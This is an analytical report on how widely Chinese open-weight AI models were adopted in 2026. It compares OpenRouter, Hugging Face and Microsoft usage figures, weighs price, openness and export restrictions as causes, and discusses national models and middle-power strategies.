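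Running an open-weight model requires chips. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, which fits on a good laptop. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Nvidia's GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the larger model needs at least four of them to answer a single question, and many more to serve a country's civil servants.

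According to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, some users run Chinese models themselves, but many pay hosting companies such as Featherless and OpenRouter, which keep their data in the United States. A European company that uses a DeepSeek model through an American host could still lose the service if the US government ordered the host to cut off foreign customers. The company could then switch to another host for the same model, which is much easier than replacing the model.

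### What OpenRouter's figures count

Most claims about the spread of Chinese models rely on data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. It measures usage in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed about 100 trillion tokens. Over half of the usage came from outside the United States, but 83% of the tokens were in English, partly because many customers are software developers. The study located customers by billing address, so all of a multinational's usage may count towards one country.

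Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage "among the top models" in 2026. These percentages have different denominators, since the first is a share of all tokens and the second excludes less popular models.

Other counts differ for similar reasons. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, which summarises a CNBC report from July 2026, gives a share of all traffic. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) counts only the nine largest developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts only the ten most-used open models each month. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) relays a Bloomberg figure that covers only American companies.

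| Period | Chinese share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest week, late 2024 | 1.2% | All tokens | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Year to November 2025 | 13% on average | All tokens | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| January 2026 | 73% | Ten most-used open models | Lambert and Brand |
| February to July 2026 | 30–46% | All tokens | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | 52% | Nine largest developers | CodeSOTA |
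| July 2026 | About 60% | American companies' tokens | eWeek |

The figures are more consistent than they look. Open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, so a 73% share of open-model tokens was about 24% of all tokens, not far below the 30% that Chinese models reached in February. The Chinese share of all tokens rose from about 1% to between 30% and 46% in under two years.

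Chinese models' share of tokens overstates their share of revenue, because the leading American models cost 10 to 30 times as much per token. If Chinese models handled 60% of tokens and all other models cost ten times as much, the Chinese models would bring in about 13% of revenue (60 ÷ 460). At 30 times the price, they would bring in about 5%.

OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. The only estimate of its size, 1–2% of the world's tokens, comes from TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a talk-show summary that states no method. The summary also reasonably notes that OpenRouter attracts people who favour open models. A bank with a contract for Claude or ChatGPT has little reason to go through a marketplace.

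Spending records give a broader view of American business. Ramp, which issues company cards and tracks customers' purchases, found that 6.1% of businesses that paid for AI in July 2026 paid for a platform serving open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune (2026). The figure excludes companies that run models on their own machines and includes some that use these platforms only for American open models. Even so, it is far below 60%.

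### Downloads and what people build on them

Hugging Face, an American website, is the main place to download open models. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models there and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times.

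Each request for a model's files counts as a download, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies a model once and serves a million customers adds one. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are useful for experiments and for running on phones but don't compete with Fable 5.

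Alibaba also accounts for most of the Chinese lead. Its Qwen models had 942 million of the Chinese downloads. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and all the other Chinese developers had 208 million combined, less than a third of the American total. After adjusting for size and time since release, Lambert and Brand found unusually strong demand for two large American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. By the same measure, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 did worse than a typical large model.

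Models that developers adapt from existing ones are probably better evidence of lasting influence, because adapting a model takes work. In February 2026, Qwen was the starting point for 69% of new adaptations on Hugging Face, up from 1% in January 2024.

### DeepSeek's share by country

Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's share of chatbot use in each country allow a rough comparison between places where American services are sold and places where they are not. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts the share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, an Associated Press story published by AM 590 The Answer, adds about 25% for Iran, 23% for Syria and 11–14% for several African countries. The share is low in North America and Europe.

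DeepSeek's share is therefore much higher where people cannot easily use American services. But if few people there use AI, a large share may still mean few users. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) estimated what proportion of each country's working-age population used any AI tool in the first half of 2025. The table multiplies this proportion by DeepSeek's share and compares the result with that of a country in the same region that has wider access to American services. Moldova and Kazakhstan also have incomes per person close to those of Belarus and Russia.

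| Country | Use any AI | Use DeepSeek (implied) | Comparison country | Use any AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 7.6% | 4.2% | Moldova | 16.7% |
| Russia | 7.6% | 3.3% | Kazakhstan | 12.7% |
| Cuba | 5.7% | 2.8% | Dominican Republic | 22.0% |

If Belarusians would otherwise have used AI as much as Moldovans do, and none of them would have chosen DeepSeek, other services would have reached 16.7% of Belarusians instead of 3.3%. DeepSeek made up about four of the roughly 13 percentage points lost. On these assumptions, most of the people who might have used an American chatbot used no chatbot at all.

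This calculation is rough. It combines shares and user counts from different halves of 2025, and it treats DeepSeek's market share as a share of users. Microsoft relies mainly on data from Windows computers, which it admits is thin for Russia and Iran. Where few people agree to share data, Microsoft adjusts its estimate towards the world average. Bright Simons, of the Ghanaian think tank IMANI, said there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa (*Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*). Microsoft also sells a competing chatbot, and its president, Brad Smith, used the findings to warn about Chinese subsidies.

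Several other things separate these countries from their neighbours:

- **Price.** DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no bank card. Most Russian cards stopped working abroad in 2022, so in Russia a free service also gets round a restriction.
- **Phones.** The Associated Press reports that DeepSeek's share tended to be higher where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies.
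- **Politics.** Belarus, Cuba and Russia have close relations with China, and their governments distrust American technology.
- **Local rivals.** Microsoft found hardly any use of DeepSeek in Israel and South Korea, where established services already met local needs.

Iran faces American sanctions comparable to Cuba's, yet DeepSeek's share there is about half as large, which suggests that restrictions alone do not explain DeepSeek's adoption. Between early 2025 and early 2026, total AI use rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with about 18% worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). But it also rose by 26% in Kazakhstan, so the absence of American services may not be the reason.

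Microsoft's estimates also count only visits to DeepSeek's own chatbot, which runs on servers that the company or the Chinese government can switch off. A ministry in Minsk that downloaded DeepSeek's model and ran it on its own machines would not appear in the data.

### National models built on Qwen

Governments that want their own model rarely train one from scratch. They can take an open model, train it further on local languages or particular tasks, and publish it under a national name. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think as examples built on Qwen, and see them as part of a rational response to unreliable American supply.

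The dates and the stated reasons fit that explanation poorly. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, develops the Sea-Lion models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, both American, and released one based on Qwen in November 2025 because it wanted a model that already handled many Asian languages and was small enough to run on a laptop. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released K2-Think with G42 in September 2025, using a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Its researchers wanted to show that a fairly small model could match much larger ones at mathematical reasoning.

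Both institutions chose Qwen months before the United States restricted access to any model. The AI Diffusion Rule had put both countries in its capped group earlier that year, so concern about American supply may have been part of the reason. But most developers were choosing Qwen at the time, and a Singaporean engineer looking for the best free model of that size would probably have picked it under any American policy.

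K2-Think also shows that buyers mix suppliers. G42 had by then removed its Chinese hardware to qualify for American chips, but it still helped build the model on the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model. American officials had worried that Huawei equipment might leak secrets or tie the country to China, and model weights stored on G42's own servers pose much less of either risk. In January 2026 the university released a second version that replaced Qwen with a base model it had trained itself.

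After the June block, some countries discussed Chinese models as a safeguard. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year (about $5 billion) and calls to adopt open-source and Chinese models. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, so a change there would matter. But these proposals were made within two days of the order. National models begun on Chinese weights after June 2026 would be better evidence of a shift.

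### Price, openness and restriction as causes

American companies are the clearest test of whether restrictions push buyers to Chinese models, because they could buy American models throughout, apart from the 18 days when Fable 5 was offline. Chinese models still handled about 60% of their tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026, which suggests that restriction is not the main reason buyers choose them.

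Price explains this much better. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, against $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Fortune (2026). A company that processes ten billion input tokens a month would pay $1,400 for V4 Flash and $50,000 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is the stronger model, so DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro is a fairer comparison. It costs about a twelfth as much as GPT-5.5 and performs comparably on benchmarks. The American startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive said saved millions of dollars.

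The timing also points to price as the reason for the move to Chinese models. They passed 30% of OpenRouter's traffic in February 2026, four months before the June block, and had been growing quickly since the middle of 2025. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the five most-used models on the site in mid-July were Chinese, and that companies were moving to cheaper models before Moonshot released Kimi K3 that week. OpenRouter could use its customers' billing locations to check whether the June order added to this growth. If foreign accounts moved to Chinese models faster than American ones after 12 June, distrust of Washington would be a likely reason.

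Restriction may affect the supply of open models more than the demand for them. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied how often programmers copied the code repositories of language-model projects on GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies rose by 143 per thousand repositories for projects associated with China and by 12 per thousand for those associated with the United States. The gap was widest around controls on chips.

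This supports the idea that chip controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models, which they can adapt to whatever hardware they have, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not prove it. DeepSeek released its two best-known models within weeks of new American rules in December 2024 and January 2025, and successful releases also lead people to copy code. Beijing had encouraged open collaboration since its "Internet Plus" plan of 2015, long before the chip controls. Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights. A company that cannot get enough chips to serve foreign customers can let foreign hosts run its models, and a little-known company gains users faster by giving its model away.

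Openness matters most to governments. A cheap service would have been enough for Lindy, but Singapore could not have trained Sea-Lion further without the weights. Openness also makes a Chinese model safer than a Chinese chatbot for a customer who expects another block. The evidence suggests that companies choose Chinese models for their price, people in Belarus or Cuba because American models are unavailable, and governments for control over the model. American export policy directly affects only availability and control, which so far account for much less of the measured use than price.

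### How long the Chinese lead could last

Users of open models have changed suppliers quickly. In early 2024 the French company Mistral's models were the most popular starting point for new adaptations, and Europe's share reached 58%. Meta's Llama led later that year, and then Alibaba's Qwen overtook it. By February 2026 Europe's share was 4%. On OpenRouter, Llama fell from 37% of open-model tokens in January 2025 to almost nothing a year later. Developers could leave Alibaba just as quickly. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that DeepSeek struggled to keep a stable group of early users, although some who left came back after trying other models.

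The best open models still trail the best closed ones, and Fortune describes the American lead as "measured in months". In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis on 3 December. The best free alternative is therefore Chinese, but customers who need the strongest model for difficult programming or research still have to buy an American one. For translating documents or answering customers' questions, a model from a few months ago is usually good enough.

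The best Chinese models may not stay open. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba's choices matter most because it accounts for about four-fifths of Chinese downloads. Most of those downloads are of small models, which it may well keep publishing to attract customers to the large ones it sells. Governments that built on Qwen could keep using the models they have, but would have to look elsewhere for a successor to the largest ones.

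Beijing could also restrict releases. Developers must already pass a security assessment and register a model before they offer it to the Chinese public, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The requirement covers services inside China, but adding a similar check on publishing weights abroad would be a small legal step. For now, policy favors open releases. Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026, and cheap models that spread across Africa and Asia extend China's influence.

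The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot chose to remove material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%. Anyone can now download a model with most of the original hacking ability, which weakens the case for blocking similar abilities in a closed American model, but not the case for blocking much stronger ones.

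### American and European open models

The United States can respond to Chinese open models by restricting their use or by offering better ones. Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek over security concerns. A ban on Chinese models would take cheap tools away from American companies and reduce the pressure on American developers to lower their prices. A large group of American technology companies, including most of the AI laboratories, warned of these drawbacks in an open letter in July 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Foreign governments would also have little reason to follow a ban that left them dependent on American suppliers.

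Offering alternatives is more promising. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Per completed task, Ergo costs about an eighth as much. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, so developers who care only about performance may still choose Kimi. Ergo is more useful to a ministry or bank that wants its own copy of a model but cannot accept a Chinese one.

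Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in October, and the US Department of Energy has begun a Genesis Open Models Initiative for scientific research. Once a customer has downloaded an open-weight model, it is not subject to a "kill switch". This makes an American open model more reassuring to foreign buyers than any promise not to repeat the June order. But Washington loses the power to cut off access, and the company loses much of the income from selling it. American companies are therefore likely to publish their second-best models and keep the strongest closed. That may be enough to compete with Chinese developers who are starting to do the same.

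### The middle powers' proposal

Countries that can match neither the United States nor China are looking for a way to depend less on either. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that Japan, South Korea and Europe pool whatever requires scale, such as large training runs, computing capacity, testing and energy investment. Under this arrangement, which Brookings calls "modular sovereignty", each country would keep control of its own applications, languages and data. Open-weight models, including Chinese ones, would serve as a fallback if these countries lost access to closed systems.

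In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's economic model, a fallback weakens a supplier's power over a customer even if nobody uses it. The middle powers' own AI model would not have to beat Claude to be worth having, but it would have to be better than the free Chinese one. Brookings concedes that cheap Chinese models weaken the commercial case for building it, and suggests concentrating on hospitals, electricity grids, railways and factories, where regulators may reject a Chinese system at any price.

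Brookings would use public purchasing to create demand. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and the EU and its member states have offered up to €10 billion for new AI "gigafactories". Committing 0.5% of one year's purchases would match that sum without a new tax or common borrowing. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour local suppliers. Brookings wants governments to use the security exceptions fully, but accepts that these do not permit general protectionism.

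Dependence on American chips is the weak point for countries that want to train their own models. Japan's Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so Washington could delay it by refusing an export licence. Brookings proposes joint stockpiles of chips and support for Japanese and Korean manufacturers, but accepts that these would not close the gap. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) similarly recommends partnerships built on complementary strengths instead of full independence. Chatham House suggests smaller, more efficient models, which would reduce the number of American chips a country needs.

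Noetra expects its first broad model around 2028, and the EU's gigafactories will not open before about the middle of that year. Until then, a middle power that loses access to American models will mostly have to rely on Chinese open-weight models running on American chips it already owns.
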